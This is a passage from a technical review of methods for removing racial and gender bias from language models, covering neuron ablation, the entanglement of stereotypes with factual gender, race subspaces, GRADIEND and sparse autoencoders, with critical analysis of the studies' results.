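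Differences in the size of the neuron sets complicate this conclusion. Ma and colleagues zeroed the whole set when testing the same prompt, but only the neurons that appeared in all nine sets for the other two tests. They note that the neurons from other contexts involved the fewest changes to the model. Zeroing fewer neurons would normally have less effect, even if they were the right ones. A more direct test would zero the complete set for televisions and measure offers for bicycles, with a random set of the same size as a control. The result for other contexts is also evidence that some neurons affect offers in more than one context, since zeroing the neurons common to nine prompts about matters such as skiing, tax preparation and childcare removed 37% of the difference in offers for goods.

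Damage is harder to assess here than in the multilingual experiment because there was no general test of ability. At least 98% of answers stayed within the unmodified model's range of prices, but that range covers all the prompts, so a price suitable for a chair could count as a reasonable offer for a car. More erratic answers could also shrink the SMD. If the difference stayed at $59 and the standard deviation rose to $300, the SMD would be −0.20. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with earth mover's distance, which measures how much one distribution must change to match another, so greater variability is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

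### Forty per cent or 0.40 per cent

Ma and colleagues also compared the sets directly and found that between 12% and 16% of the neurons selected for a service, activity or financial question appeared in the set for a given product. They call this overlap small and present it as further evidence that bias depends on context.

Whether 12% is small depends on the size of the sets. Ma and colleagues give their cut-offs as 0.40 for Black names and 0.35 for white names, and call them percentages. Read literally, these are the top 0.40% and 0.35% of neurons, but 0.40 is also a common way to write 40%. The range they searched, from 0.05 to 0.50, fits either reading. Both need checking because nothing else in the paper shows which is right.

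Each set is at most as large as the top group for Black names and at least as large as the difference between the two cut-offs, because taking out the top group for white names can remove no more neurons than that group contains. The expected overlap with a random set equals the share of all neurons that the random set contains.

| Reading of 0.40 and 0.35 | Size of each set | Overlap expected by chance | Measured overlap |
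|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 35% | 5% to 40% of neurons | 5% to 40% | 12% to 16% |
| 0.40% and 0.35% | 0.05% to 0.40% of neurons | 0.05% to 0.40% | 12% to 16% |

On the first reading, the overlap is at most about three times the level expected by chance and could be below it. On the second, it is at least 30 times that level. The measured overlap therefore can't support the claim that different contexts have mostly separate neurons until the size of the sets is known.

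Whichever reading is correct, the selection rule can also select neurons when the names make no difference. With 100 neurons, cut-offs of 40 and 35, and two identical rankings, it would still select the neurons in places 36 to 40. A neuron that ranks between the cut-offs for many prompts could therefore appear in many sets without responding to race.

The format of the answer may also affect the overlap. Questions about services shared the most neurons with questions about purchases, and questions about activities shared the fewest. Questions about services and purchases both ask for an amount in dollars, while questions about activities ask for hours per week. Some of the shared neurons may just help the model produce a price.

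Pan and colleagues found much better transfer. The neurons they chose using questions about race worked just as well for gender. The two results don't contradict each other if strengthening those neurons mainly makes the model less certain, because that would help with any kind of bias.

### Developers, deployers and legal responsibility

Ma and colleagues argue from their experiments that companies that deploy a model should carry legal responsibility for its biases. If a few neurons caused racial bias everywhere, the model's developer could remove them once, for every user. If bias depends on context, the deploying company can better find and correct it, because it knows what the model is for and often has private data that the developer lacks.

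Ma and colleagues discuss *Mobley v. Workday*, an American case about software that Workday supplies to employers for screening job applications. The court refused to treat the software differently from human decision-makers. Ma and colleagues doubt that extending liability to the developer of a general-purpose model would be as effective, unless the developer could get data about the specific use. In Stanford Law School's *Bias in Large Language Models*, an article about the research, co-author Julian Nyarko is less absolute and sees good reasons to hold developers accountable for some harms. The article suggests that regulators could require deployers to audit their systems for bias.

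The experiments give some support for testing a model in the setting where people will use it. A developer who repaired the model with prompts about services, activities and finance would have left well over half of the difference in purchase offers. But the evidence comes from one model, one kind of bias and one way of choosing neurons. Stanford Law School lists hiring among the contexts studied, but the prompts in the paper concern purchases, services, activities and household finance, and none resembles the decisions in the Workday case.

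The experiments also don't show that deployers are better able to repair a model. Even if zeroing one set of neurons transfers poorly to another task, the developer might still repair the model by retraining it on many tasks. Zeroing neurons also requires access to the model's internals. Stanford Law School's own example of a deployer is an online retailer that uses OpenAI's models for product recommendations. The retailer could measure the bias in its recommendations, but it would need OpenAI's help to zero any neurons.

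## Neurons that carry both stereotypes and facts about gender

A language model that continues "The mother laughed because" with "she" is using the meaning of "mother", but if it continues "The nurse laughed because" with "she", it is using a stereotype, since a nurse can be any gender. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) calls the first association factual gender and the second stereotypical gender. *Don't Forget About Pronouns* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2022) also counts gender as factual when the context reveals it. For example, after "The nurse finished his shift", the right pronoun for the nurse is "he", regardless of the stereotype.

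Debiasing should weaken a model's gender stereotypes but keep its factual information about gender. Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) write in *Dual Debiasing* that a chatbot needs this information to keep using the pronouns a person prefers, and that a model without it could not name the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. They add that the need is greater in languages such as German, where a female doctor is "die Ärztin" and a male doctor is "der Arzt".

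Zeroing neurons can remove a gender stereotype while keeping facts about gender only if different neurons produce the two. If the same neuron raises the probability of "she" after both "nurse" and "mother", zeroing it weakens both the stereotype and the fact.

### A test with two halves

CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet don't check whether a model still knows that mothers are female. Zakizadeh, Eskandari Miandoab and Pilehvar (2023), in *DiFair*, therefore built a test that measures neutrality and knowledge together. It has 2,506 sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, each with one gendered word left blank. In 984 of them the rest of the sentence settles the gender, and in the other 1,522 it doesn't. For each sentence, they compare the model's most probable male word with its most probable female word:

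specific score = average of |p(male) − p(female)| where the gender is settled
neutral score = 1 − average of |p(male) − p(female)| where it is open
combined score = 2 × specific × neutral / (specific + neutral)

The combined score is low if either half is low. A model that gave every gendered word a probability near zero would have an almost perfect neutral score but a combined score close to 0. A human annotator reached 93.85 out of 100.

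| | Specific | Neutral | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 58.02 | 63.91 | 60.82 |
| Retrained with more dropout | 55.17 | 68.59 | 61.15 |
| Retrained on text with gendered words swapped | 34.05 | 86.44 | 48.85 |
| Auto-Debias | 13.91 | 91.80 | 24.16 |
| DistilBERT | 30.05 | 93.55 | 45.49 |

Auto-Debias searches for prompts on which a model's predictions differ most between the genders, then trains the model to make those predictions equal. It greatly improved BERT's neutrality but cut its specific score by three quarters. None of these methods zeroes selected neurons, so methods other than ablation can also remove factual information about gender.

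DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, looks the most neutral, although nobody had debiased it. In sentences where the gender is settled, its first choice for the blank was a male or female word only 58% of the time, compared with 80% for BERT. Its neutral score may therefore reflect weak predictions.

The specific score measures how strongly a model favors one gender, but not whether that gender is correct. Because it uses the absolute difference, a model that called a king "she" would score as well as one that called him "he" with equal confidence.

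### Crossing cues with answers

GKnow names the expected answer for each prompt, which avoids this problem. Veloso and Schütze use five kinds of cue: a pronoun, a word for gender, a first name, a noun with factual gender, and a stereotyped occupation or trait. The answer can be of any of the same five kinds, except the kind already used as the cue, which gives 20 types of prompt. Six of them look like this, with the expected answer in italics:

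| Cue | Answer is a pronoun | Answer is a gender |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Mary is nice, isn't *she* | Mary identifies as *female* |
| Factual noun | The sister is nice, isn't *she* | The sister identifies as *female* |
| Stereotype | The nurse is nice, isn't *she* | The nurse identifies as *female* |

A prompt counts as stereotypical if the cue or the answer is a stereotype, so "She is a *nurse*" qualifies too. The full set has 91,490 prompts, of which Veloso and Schütze used 6,992. The stereotypes come from 40 occupations and 62 adjectives. The adjectives include "feminine" and "masculine", so a few of the stereotyped prompts are closer to definitions than to stereotypes. The main experiments use only prompts whose answer is a pronoun or a gender, because the models gave the expected answer a probability well under 1% on the other types of prompt.

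### Circuits for stereotypes also solve factual prompts

Before looking at neurons, Veloso and Schütze searched for circuits. A circuit is a part of the network, made up of components and the connections between them, that can perform a task largely on its own. Their method, EAP-IG, applies integrated gradients to connections. It needs a second version of each prompt in which the subject has the opposite gender, for example with a man in place of the nurse. The score of the connection from component u to component v is

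score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/5) Σₖ₌₁⁵ ∂L / ∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the activations of u for the original and altered prompts, and L measures performance on the task. The method computes the gradient at five points on the way from the altered prompt to the original. Veloso and Schütze then kept the highest-scoring connections, adding 10,000 at a time, until the circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's performance.

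The researchers tested for entanglement by using circuits found on one type of prompt to solve another type. The table shows the share of Llama-3.1-8B's performance that each circuit recovered. Each circuit comes from prompts that ask for the same kind of answer.

| Prompts to solve | Circuit found on factual nouns | Circuit found on stereotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun after a factual noun | 88% | 87% |
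| Pronoun after a stereotype | 75% | 89% |
| Gender after a factual noun | 81% | 83% |
| Gender after a stereotype | 71% | 80% |

The stereotype circuits handle factual nouns about as well as the circuits found on those nouns. The factual circuits do somewhat worse on stereotypes but still recover most of the performance. On prompts with a pronoun as the cue, the gender circuit for stereotypes recovers 100% of the performance, while the circuit found on those prompts recovers 91%. Veloso and Schütze explain that a circuit only has to be good enough for its own task, so another circuit can do better.

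Circuit size may contribute to this result. The two circuits share only 8% of their combined connections, but the overlap would be the same if a circuit of 10,000 connections lay entirely inside one of 125,000. A much larger circuit contains more of the model and should perform better on almost any task, related or not. Testing equally large circuits from a task unrelated to gender would show how much of the transfer is specific to gender.

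The kind of answer also matters a great deal. The circuit for pronouns after stereotypes recovered only 37% of the performance when the prompts asked for a gender after the same kind of stereotype. The neurons show a similar pattern. Veloso and Schütze ranked Llama's feed-forward neurons separately for each type of prompt and compared the top 100:

| Two lists of 100 neurons | Shared in Llama | Shared in Olmo-7B |
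|---|---|---|
| Pronoun prompts: factual nouns and stereotypes | 70 | 84 |
| Gender prompts: factual nouns and stereotypes | 57 | 76 |
| Stereotypes: pronoun prompts and gender prompts | 9 | 22 |

Two random lists would almost never share a neuron. Most of the top neurons seem to help produce a particular kind of word, such as "she" or "female", whether the reason is a fact or a stereotype. If the method had found neurons for the stereotype about nurses, the last row should show a high overlap, because both lists come from stereotypes.

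### Zeroing 50 neurons

For the ablation test, Veloso and Schütze took stereotyped prompts whose answer is a gender and scored each neuron by its contribution to the probability of the expected answer. They zeroed the 10 or 50 highest-scoring neurons and tested the model on other prompts. They measured the expected answer, the opposite gender, and a neutral answer, which was "they" for pronouns and "person" for gender.

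| | Stereotyped: expected | Opposite | Third | Factual: expected | Opposite | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unmodified | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
| 10 neurons zeroed | 63.6% | 26.4% | 10.0% | 90.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| 50 neurons zeroed | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Olmo, unmodified | 63.7% | 26.6% | 9.7% | 90.1% | 8.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 neurons zeroed | 56.3% | 29.2% | 14.6% | 85.5% | 11.4% | 3.1% |
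| 50 neurons zeroed | 56.3% | 31.1% | 12.6% | 82.8% | 13.5% | 3.7% |

The three probabilities add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they appear to be shares of the three answers' combined probability. Llama's actual probability for the expected word was about 10% on the stereotyped gender prompts used in training. The table therefore doesn't show how often the altered model would give an answer other than these three.

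Veloso and Schütze conclude that bias and factual gender are "severely" entangled. With 50 neurons zeroed in Llama, the expected answer lost 20.6 points on stereotyped prompts and 11.6 on factual ones. The factual loss is statistically significant, but it is little more than half the stereotype loss, and with 10 neurons zeroed it is only a third. By this measure, the neurons matter more for stereotypes than for facts, so "partly entangled" would describe Llama better. "Severely" fits Olmo, where zeroing 50 neurons led to losses of 7.4 points on stereotypes and 7.3 on facts. Going from 10 to 50 neurons in Olmo added almost nothing to the stereotype loss but raised the factual loss from 4.6 points to 7.3.

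On stereotyped prompts, the ablation lowered the probability Llama gave to both genders and raised that of the third answer by the same total amount. Counting only the two genders, the stereotyped one's share fell from 70% to 66%, while the correct one's share on factual prompts fell from 93% to 87%. So the ablation hardly changed how strongly Llama associated nurses with women, and it weakened the association between mothers and women more.

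Whether a shift to the third answer is an improvement depends on the prompt. "They" is a good pronoun for a nurse about whom nothing else is known, but "person" does not answer a question about the nurse's gender. The results combine both kinds of prompt. Much of the shift was probably towards "person", because the zeroed neurons were identified using gender prompts and have little in common with the pronoun neurons.

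### Checks on the ablation

Zeroing 50 random neurons in Llama changed these probabilities by at most 0.02 points, which rules out a general effect of removing that many neurons. When Veloso and Schütze zeroed neurons that ranked high only for stereotypes, the probability of the expected answer on stereotyped prompts rose by 0.3 points instead of falling. This supports entanglement, because the neurons that affected stereotypes were evidently the shared ones. But excluding the shared neurons probably also excluded the highest-scoring ones, so the remaining neurons may have had little effect on anything. Comparing them with shared neurons of equal score would distinguish between the two explanations.

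The replacement value matters too. These are the changes in the probability of the expected answer, in points, when Veloso and Schütze set the 50 neurons to zero or to their mean activation:

| | Stereotyped, zero | Factual, zero | Stereotyped, mean | Factual, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | −20.6 | −11.6 | −6.1 | −3.3 |
| Olmo | −7.4 | −7.3 | −13.9 | −32.5 |

In Llama, setting the neurons to their mean instead of zero eliminated more than two thirds of both the stereotype loss and the factual loss. Much of the effect of zeroing therefore came from moving the neurons away from their usual level. In Olmo, setting them to the mean did far more harm than setting them to zero, and the factual loss was more than twice the stereotype loss. Part of this was general damage, since the share of StereoSet items on which Olmo preferred the meaningless option also rose from 12.5% to 21.2%. All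 four comparisons show a factual loss, but its size relative to the stereotype loss varies too much for a single ratio to describe how entangled stereotypes and facts are in these neurons.

Veloso and Schütze chose neurons by attributing the probability of a single word, such as "female" after "nurse", which also made entanglement likely. The GKnow results therefore don't show how the gap method of Liu and colleagues would perform on factual prompts. That method did much less damage than single-word scores on StereoSet, and it might preserve more facts about gender, but a neuron that separates "he" from "she" after "nurse" could do the same after "mother".

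### When a bias test records damage as success

Altering Llama reduced the average gap between the male and female answers from 21.8 points to 7.5 on stereotype prompts, and from 43.8 to 18.0 on factual prompts. On stereotype prompts, the expected answer also fell from 67.7% to 47.0%. Someone who tested the model only on stereotypes would see an improvement and miss the change on factual prompts.

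StereoSet results are misleading in the same way, but less so. Veloso and Schütze used its 104 gender items in which the blank comes last. With 50 neurons zeroed, Llama chose the stereotyped option 63 times instead of 68, the anti-stereotyped one 24 times instead of 21, and a meaningless one two more times than before. A rough ICAT score, calculated from these first choices, rises from 40 to 46. Veloso and Schütze found that none of the changes in Llama's StereoSet probabilities were statistically significant. Someone who looked only at the scores could still report a small gain in fairness with almost no loss of language ability, and would miss that the model had become more than twice as likely to give a wrong or evasive answer on factual prompts.

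DiFair does detect the damage. On the 63 neutral sentences that suited Llama, the gap between male and female words fell from 6.5 points to 2.2, which looks like greater fairness. But on the 49 sentences with a settled gender, the gap fell from 45.6 points to 15.3. The combined score, calculated with the formula of Zakizadeh and colleagues, drops from about 61 to 26.

Both gaps shrank by two thirds, as they would if zeroing made every gendered word two thirds less likely, a more extreme version of the effect in DistilBERT. An experiment on Olmo suggests a similar effect. Veloso and Schütze zeroed the top five neurons for pronouns after stereotypes and counted the kinds of words among the model's ten most probable continuations. Personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while verbs in their base form rose from 232 to 344. Apparently those five neurons made the model more likely to produce a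 pronoun, in addition to any influence on which pronoun it produced. Gamboa and colleagues' ablation, which reduced Llama's general accuracy somewhat, could have had similar side effects that BBQ would not detect.

### Reading a neuron through the words it promotes

Some of the shared neurons have a recognisable function. To find them, Veloso and Schütze used the logit lens, which multiplies a neuron's outgoing weights wₙ by the matrix U that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into word scores:

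word scores of neuron n = U wₙ

When the neuron's activation is positive, the neuron makes the highest-scoring words more likely and the lowest-scoring words less likely. This result is most reliable for neurons in late layers.

Neuron 8077 in layer 31, the last layer of Olmo, is a clear example. Its highest-scoring words include "spokesman", "handsome" and "Brothers", and its lowest-scoring words are "she", "her", "herself", "She" and "woman". A positive activation therefore favours male words over female ones, as it does in some of Yu and Ananiadou's "gender neurons".

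The neuron ranks high on five types of prompt, only one of which involves stereotypes. In the other four, the model has to predict a pronoun after a gender word, a name or a factual noun, or a factual noun after a name. Suppose the neuron has an activation of 2 after "king" and 1 after "pilot". It makes "she" less likely in both cases, which is correct for the king but unfair for the pilot. The bias is in the earlier connections that activate the neuron after "pilot", not in the neuron's output. Zeroing the neuron also removes its contribution for the king, whereas weakening those connections could preserve that contribution.

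Readable words can also be misleading about what a neuron does. Veloso and Schütze call a neuron interpretable if any of its ten highest or ten lowest words is related to gender. Neuron 13342 in layer 30 of Llama meets this definition, with "him" and the German "ihn" and "ihm" at the top and "he" at the bottom. These words are all masculine, so the neuron seems to distinguish the object of a sentence from its subject. One of Olmo's neurons has "they", "he" and "she" at the top and "his" at the bottom, which is again a difference in grammar rather than gender.

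### Removing the stereotype and keeping the fact

Entangled neurons don't make a selective repair impossible. Suppose two neurons both respond to "nurse" and "mother", but in different combinations:

| | "Nurse" | "Mother" |
|---|---|---|
| Original activations | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| First neuron zeroed | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Average of the two subtracted from each | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |

Each of the two neurons carries the stereotype and the fact equally, so zeroing either neuron weakens both. Subtracting the average removes the direction in which the neurons rise together, which erases the stereotype completely and leaves the fact unchanged.

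Limisiewicz and Mareček looked for such directions in BERT and ELECTRA, a related model. They measured a noun's influence by its relative gender preference:

RGP = log [P(he) / P(she)] with the noun − log [P(he) / P(she)] with the noun left blank

If "he" is twice as likely as "she" without the noun "nurse" and half as likely after it appears, the RGP is log 0.25, or about −1.39. A trained probe rotates the hidden state and then gives each new dimension two weights, one for predicting the bias of a noun and one for predicting the factual gender of a pronoun. The bias took up 18 to 80 dimensions, depending on the model. One filter removed all of these dimensions, while another kept those with a larger weight for factual gender than for bias.

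The table gives the average squared RGP for 104 neutral nouns, which should fall to 0, and for 26 gendered nouns, which should stay high. The last two columns show how often the model filled in the right pronoun for a man or a woman in longer texts.

| | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | 0.099 | 1.363 | 81.6% | 78.1% |
| Bias removed | 0.033 | 0.061 | 77.0% | 72.4% |
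| Bias removed, facts spared | 0.010 | 0.292 | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| ELECTRA | 0.367 | 1.360 | 68.0% | 62.4% |
| Bias removed | 0.124 | 0.100 | 73.1% | 28.0% |
| Bias removed, facts spared | 0.186 | 0.901 | 75.7% | 64.2% |

Without protection for factual gender, ELECTRA's accuracy for women fell sharply while its accuracy for men rose, so the model meant to be fairer defaulted to "he". Sparing the factual dimensions prevented this and improved on the original model. But the separation was incomplete, since BERT large's preference for the right gender after nouns such as "king" and "queen" still fell by more than half, even after taking the square root of the scores.

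*Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation* (2023) continues this line of work with a permanent change to the weights of Llama models that doesn't affect their size or the compute needed to run them. Dual Debiasing extends that method to protect factual gender information. According to the theorem behind it, the smallest change that erases the stereotype leaves the fact intact if the two occupy directions at right angles and are independent of each other given the hidden state. Limisiewicz and colleagues expect real models to violate these conditions, so the practical version checks the directions associated with the stereotype one by one and keeps the few that mainly carry factual gender.

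In the 12 edited layers of Llama 2 13B, this erased about 99% of the covariance with the stereotype but also 54% to 69% of the covariance with factual gender. To see the effect on the output, they fitted a line to the model's pronoun probabilities for professions that they had not used in the edit:

P(he) − P(she) = aₛ × stereotype score + a_f × factual score + constant

Human annotators had scored each word from −1 (female) to 1 (male) on both scales. A good repair lowers aₛ and preserves a_f.

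| | aₛ | a_f |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 0.244 | 0.322 |
| Stereotype erased | 0.098 | 0.159 |
| Stereotype erased, facts spared | 0.119 | 0.206 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234 | 0.311 |
| Stereotype erased | 0.118 | 0.171 |
| Stereotype erased, facts spared | 0.128 | 0.187 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262 | 0.333 |
| Stereotype erased | 0.084 | 0.157 |
| Stereotype erased, facts spared | 0.140 | 0.209 |

Dual Debiasing roughly halved the influence of stereotypes and kept 60% to 64% of the influence of factual gender. Some of that protection may come from a weaker edit, which would preserve more of both. The ratio of stereotypical to factual influence (aₛ to a_f) is a better measure of selectivity, and lower is better. Protecting factual gender improved this ratio from 0.62 to 0.58 in the 13B model, made almost no difference in the 7B model, and worsened it from 0.54 to 0.67 in Llama 3. The results on WinoBias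 were more favourable. In Llama 3, the difference in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences fell from 36.8 to 18.7 points, as much as it did without the protection. In the other two models, the protection also had little or no adverse effect on debiasing.

Erasing gender stereotypes from a translation model can widen the gap between its accuracy for men and for women if the edit doesn't protect factual gender information. Limisiewicz and colleagues edited ALMA-R, a translation model based on Llama 2, and measured how much better it was at giving professions the right grammatical gender for men than for women. For German, this difference grew from 3.7 points to 10.0 when they erased the stereotype without protecting the facts, but was 3.3 when they protected them. The model's reliance on stereotypes fell from 30.5 points to 20.5 without protection and 22.6 with it. For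 Czech, the difference between men and women grew from 2.1 to 17.7 without protection and to 14.6 with it. A setting that protected more of the factual directions limited the Czech difference to 7.2, but changed the German one to −10.1, meaning the model did better for women than for men.

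## When the information is spread over many neurons

Dual Debiasing edits directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, instead of switching neurons off. Entanglement is one reason to work with directions, but a more basic one is that a network can store gender in the joint activity of many neurons, so that each neuron alone reveals little about it. Researchers call this distributed coding. Training rewards correct outputs and does not require a separate neuron for each property.

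### Gender along the diagonal

Suppose that two neurons have these activations for five women and five men:

| | Activations of neurons 1 and 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Women | (1, 9), (3, 7), (5, 5), (7, 3), (9, 1) | 10 |
| Men | (0, 8), (2, 6), (4, 4), (6, 2), (8, 0) | 8 |

The best cut-off on either neuron 1 or neuron 2 alone classifies six of the ten people correctly, but a cut-off on the sum of their activations classifies all ten. On a graph with one neuron's activation on each axis, gender varies along the diagonal where both activations rise together.

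A selectivity score would miss both neurons. Each averages 5 for women and 4 for men, with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so Cohen's d is 0.35. You et al. required a Cohen's d of at least 0.5.

Ablation would find the neurons but give a confusing result. Suppose that later layers classify anyone with a sum above 9 as a woman. If neuron 1 is set to zero, no sum exceeds 9, so the network classifies all ten people as men. Setting neuron 2 to zero has the same effect. A researcher could therefore mistake either one for "the female neuron", although each alone is almost useless for telling women from men.

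Editing the direction works better. If we set the sum to 9 for everyone and keep the difference between the two neurons, the woman at (1, 9) and the man at (0, 8) both move to (0.5, 8.5). Nothing in the layer now distinguishes women from men. The difference, which might encode education, is unchanged.

### More properties than neurons

The toy layer has two neurons and two properties, so it could give each property its own neuron. A language model represents far more properties, or features, than it has neurons in a layer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that some neurons must then respond to several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and people's names.

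*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. In its example, a small network has to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network keeps only the most important features if they are usually active together, but if each is rarely active, it can store more of them by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

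Suppose the five directions are evenly spaced around a circle, 72 degrees apart. When only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, reading along its own direction gives 1. Reading along the two neighbouring directions gives 0.31, and along the other two −0.81. If the network subtracts 0.31 from each reading and replaces negative results with zero, only feature 1 remains.

The scheme fails when certain features are active together. If features 1 and 3 are both active, reading along either gives 0.19, while reading along feature 2, which lies between them, gives 0.62. After the subtraction, the network detects feature 2, which is absent, and misses features 1 and 3. If feature 2 were "female", the network would treat a text with features 1 and 3 as a text about a woman.

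Gender may not be stored in superposition. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that superposition suits rare features best and that frequent ones may need cleaner directions, and gender is very common in text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also cautions that a neuron responding to several things isn't proof of superposition. For example, the two neurons in the first example both respond to gender and education, but their layer has no more features than neurons.

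### A race subspace for admissions and hiring

Representing a property may take several directions, which together form a subspace. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, searched for a subspace that represents race. They gave Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct fictional applications to universities and employers. Each application listed a person's qualifications and a name typical of Asian, Black, Latino or white people, and the model answered yes or no.

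Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four decisions for the same qualifications, averaged over all profiles and multiplied by 100. A profile scores 50 if the model accepts it with two of the names and rejects it with the other two. Telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its admissions bias score from 13.54 to 19.60 and lowered its acceptance rate by 25 percentage points.

Nguyen and Tan found the subspace with distributed alignment search. The method takes two applications, a target t and a source s, and records the model's decision for the target's qualifications with the source's name. It then runs the target unchanged, except that it replaces part of the hidden state H:

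H(t)′ = P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

P keeps the part of the state inside the subspace, and P⊥ keeps the rest. The method adjusts the subspace until this swap produces the same decisions as the change of name. In the two-neuron layer, swapping along the diagonal would take the sum from the source and the difference from the target, changing the woman's state (1, 9) to the man's state (0, 8).

At the last token of Gemma's prompts, the swap matched the effect of changing the name in up to 85% of cases for admissions and 84% for hiring, where guessing would give about 50%. LLaMA's best figure was 72%. The subspace had 500 of Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, so race was not represented by a single direction here. The subspace may also contain more than race, because the method reproduces the effect of a name, and names can suggest social class too.

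To reduce bias, Nguyen and Tan either replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average over all races or removed the subspace.

| Gemma | Bias score | Asian | Black | Latino | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, unmodified | 13.54 | 58.00% | 49.75% | 51.75% | 62.00% |
| Race averaged | 5.75 | 59.50% | 62.75% | 61.75% | 57.50% |
| Race removed | 2.60 | 61.25% | 63.75% | 64.50% | 62.25% |
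| Random subspace removed | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Hiring, unmodified | 8.55 | 63.75% | 62.00% | 62.25% | 69.50% |
| Race averaged | 5.31 | 66.00% | 67.50% | 67.25% | 66.00% |
| Race removed | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In Gemma, both edits, removing the race subspace and averaging, raised the acceptance rates of Black and Latino applicants in admissions and kept the model usable. Removing a random subspace of the same size made Gemma reject everyone, which gives a perfect bias score because all groups have the same acceptance rate. In hiring, removing the race subspace also made Gemma reject everyone, so only averaging worked on both tasks. In LLaMA, the edits reduced bias in admissions but not in hiring.

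Another control suggests that the name does not affect the decision only through the subspace. When Nguyen and Tan averaged the whole hidden state over a batch of applicants, the admissions score fell only to 11.94. All applicants in the batch then had the same state at that point, so the remaining differences must have come from earlier tokens, which later layers can still use.

### How far the subspace carries over

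Nguyen and Tan then used the subspace from admissions in three new settings. The table gives the bias score, with the average acceptance rate in brackets.

| New setting | Unmodified | Race averaged | Random subspace removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 7.28 (66%) | 2.67 (70%) | 3.95 (71%) |
| Admissions, profile as a list | 9.50 (41%) | 3.11 (4%) | 6.52 (64%) |
| Admissions, race stated | 22.32 (54%) | 4.83 (74%) | 23.03 (48%) |

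The paper counts hiring as a success, but removing a random subspace achieved nearly three quarters of the reduction achieved by removing the race subspace, so the race subspace has only a modest advantage. Just presenting the profile as a bulleted list made the method fail, because the model then rejected almost everyone.

Stating the applicant's race reversed Gemma's bias. The model had favoured white names, but it now accepted 18.75% of white applicants and 57% of Black applicants. Averaging the race subspace greatly reduced this gap, but averaging the whole hidden state did about as well (5.05). In LLaMA, averaging the subspace did not meaningfully reduce bias in any of the new settings.

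These results resemble those of Ma and colleagues, who identified neurons for price advice that worked less well on other kinds of question. Targeting a subspace instead of individual neurons doesn't guarantee that a repair will still work when the task, or even the layout, changes.

### One value learned from gradients

Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, look for gender in the changes that training would make to a model's weights. Take the sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could." They compute the gradient of the model's weights once with "she" as the correct answer and once with "he". Suppose that a model has three weights and the gradients are

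"she": (0.5, 0.2, −0.1)
"he": (−0.3, 0.2, −0.1)

The difference is (0.8, 0, 0). The second and third weights need the same change whichever pronoun is correct, so only the first is specific to gender.

A small separate network learns to predict this difference from the gradient g for the correct pronoun. It compresses the gradient into a single number h and expands it again:

h = tanh(wₑ · g + bₑ)
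dec(h) = h w_d + b_d

The lists wₑ and w_d each have one entry for every language model weight that the method may change. Drechsel and Herbold call h a feature neuron, but it is part of the small network, not the language model.

Across seven models, including BERT, GPT-2 and two versions of Llama 3.2, h was usually near 1 for one gender and near −1 for the other. Its average correlation with the correct label was 0.978. When words unrelated to gender were included, for which h should be 0, the average fell to 0.875, and the correlation for the larger BERT fell to 0.66.

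To rewrite a model, the method adds a multiple of the decoder's output to the weights W:

W′ = W + α dec(h)

Drechsel and Herbold tried 240 combinations of h and α and kept the one that best balanced the two genders while preserving language ability. This produces an ordinary model with new weights, which needs no intervention while it runs. The method can change every layer, including embeddings and attention blocks.

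They compared debiasing methods by their average rank on StereoSet and on SEAT, a test of associations between embeddings. The ranks are scaled from 0 to 1, and higher is better. For gender, the unmodified models scored 0.17, GRADIEND 0.46, and INLP, which repeatedly removes directions that predict gender, 0.67. GRADIEND and INLP together scored 0.88, the best result. GRADIEND alone lowered the language score on StereoSet by only 0.73 points.

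However, a version that Drechsel and Herbold had deliberately biased towards women ranked 0.51 on StereoSet, while the balanced version ranked 0.50. The test evidently can't distinguish a balanced model from one with a new bias. The training sentences also concern factual gender rather than stereotypes, since Alice is "she" because of her name. Weakening the direction they define could make the model worse at choosing pronouns for Alice, and neither bias test would detect this.

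The results for race and religion were weaker. The unmodified models ranked 0.44 for race, and the three GRADIEND versions ranged from 0.36 to 0.58. The best version, trained on Asian and white as the two groups, lowered language ability by 5.45 points. Drechsel and Herbold attribute the weaker results partly to noisier data, in which "Christian" can be a first name and "black" a colour. The choice of groups also affected what the value meant. When they trained GRADIEND on Black and white, the value often separated white from all other groups.

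### Learned features in a profession classifier

Alignment search and GRADIEND need to know in advance which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder doesn't. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state x as a much longer list of numbers a, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the state. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the equations:

a = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec a + b_dec

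Here σ is an activation function. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction x̂ with few active entries in a. Each entry is a learned feature with its own direction in the hidden state, and researchers work out what it represents from the texts that activate it.

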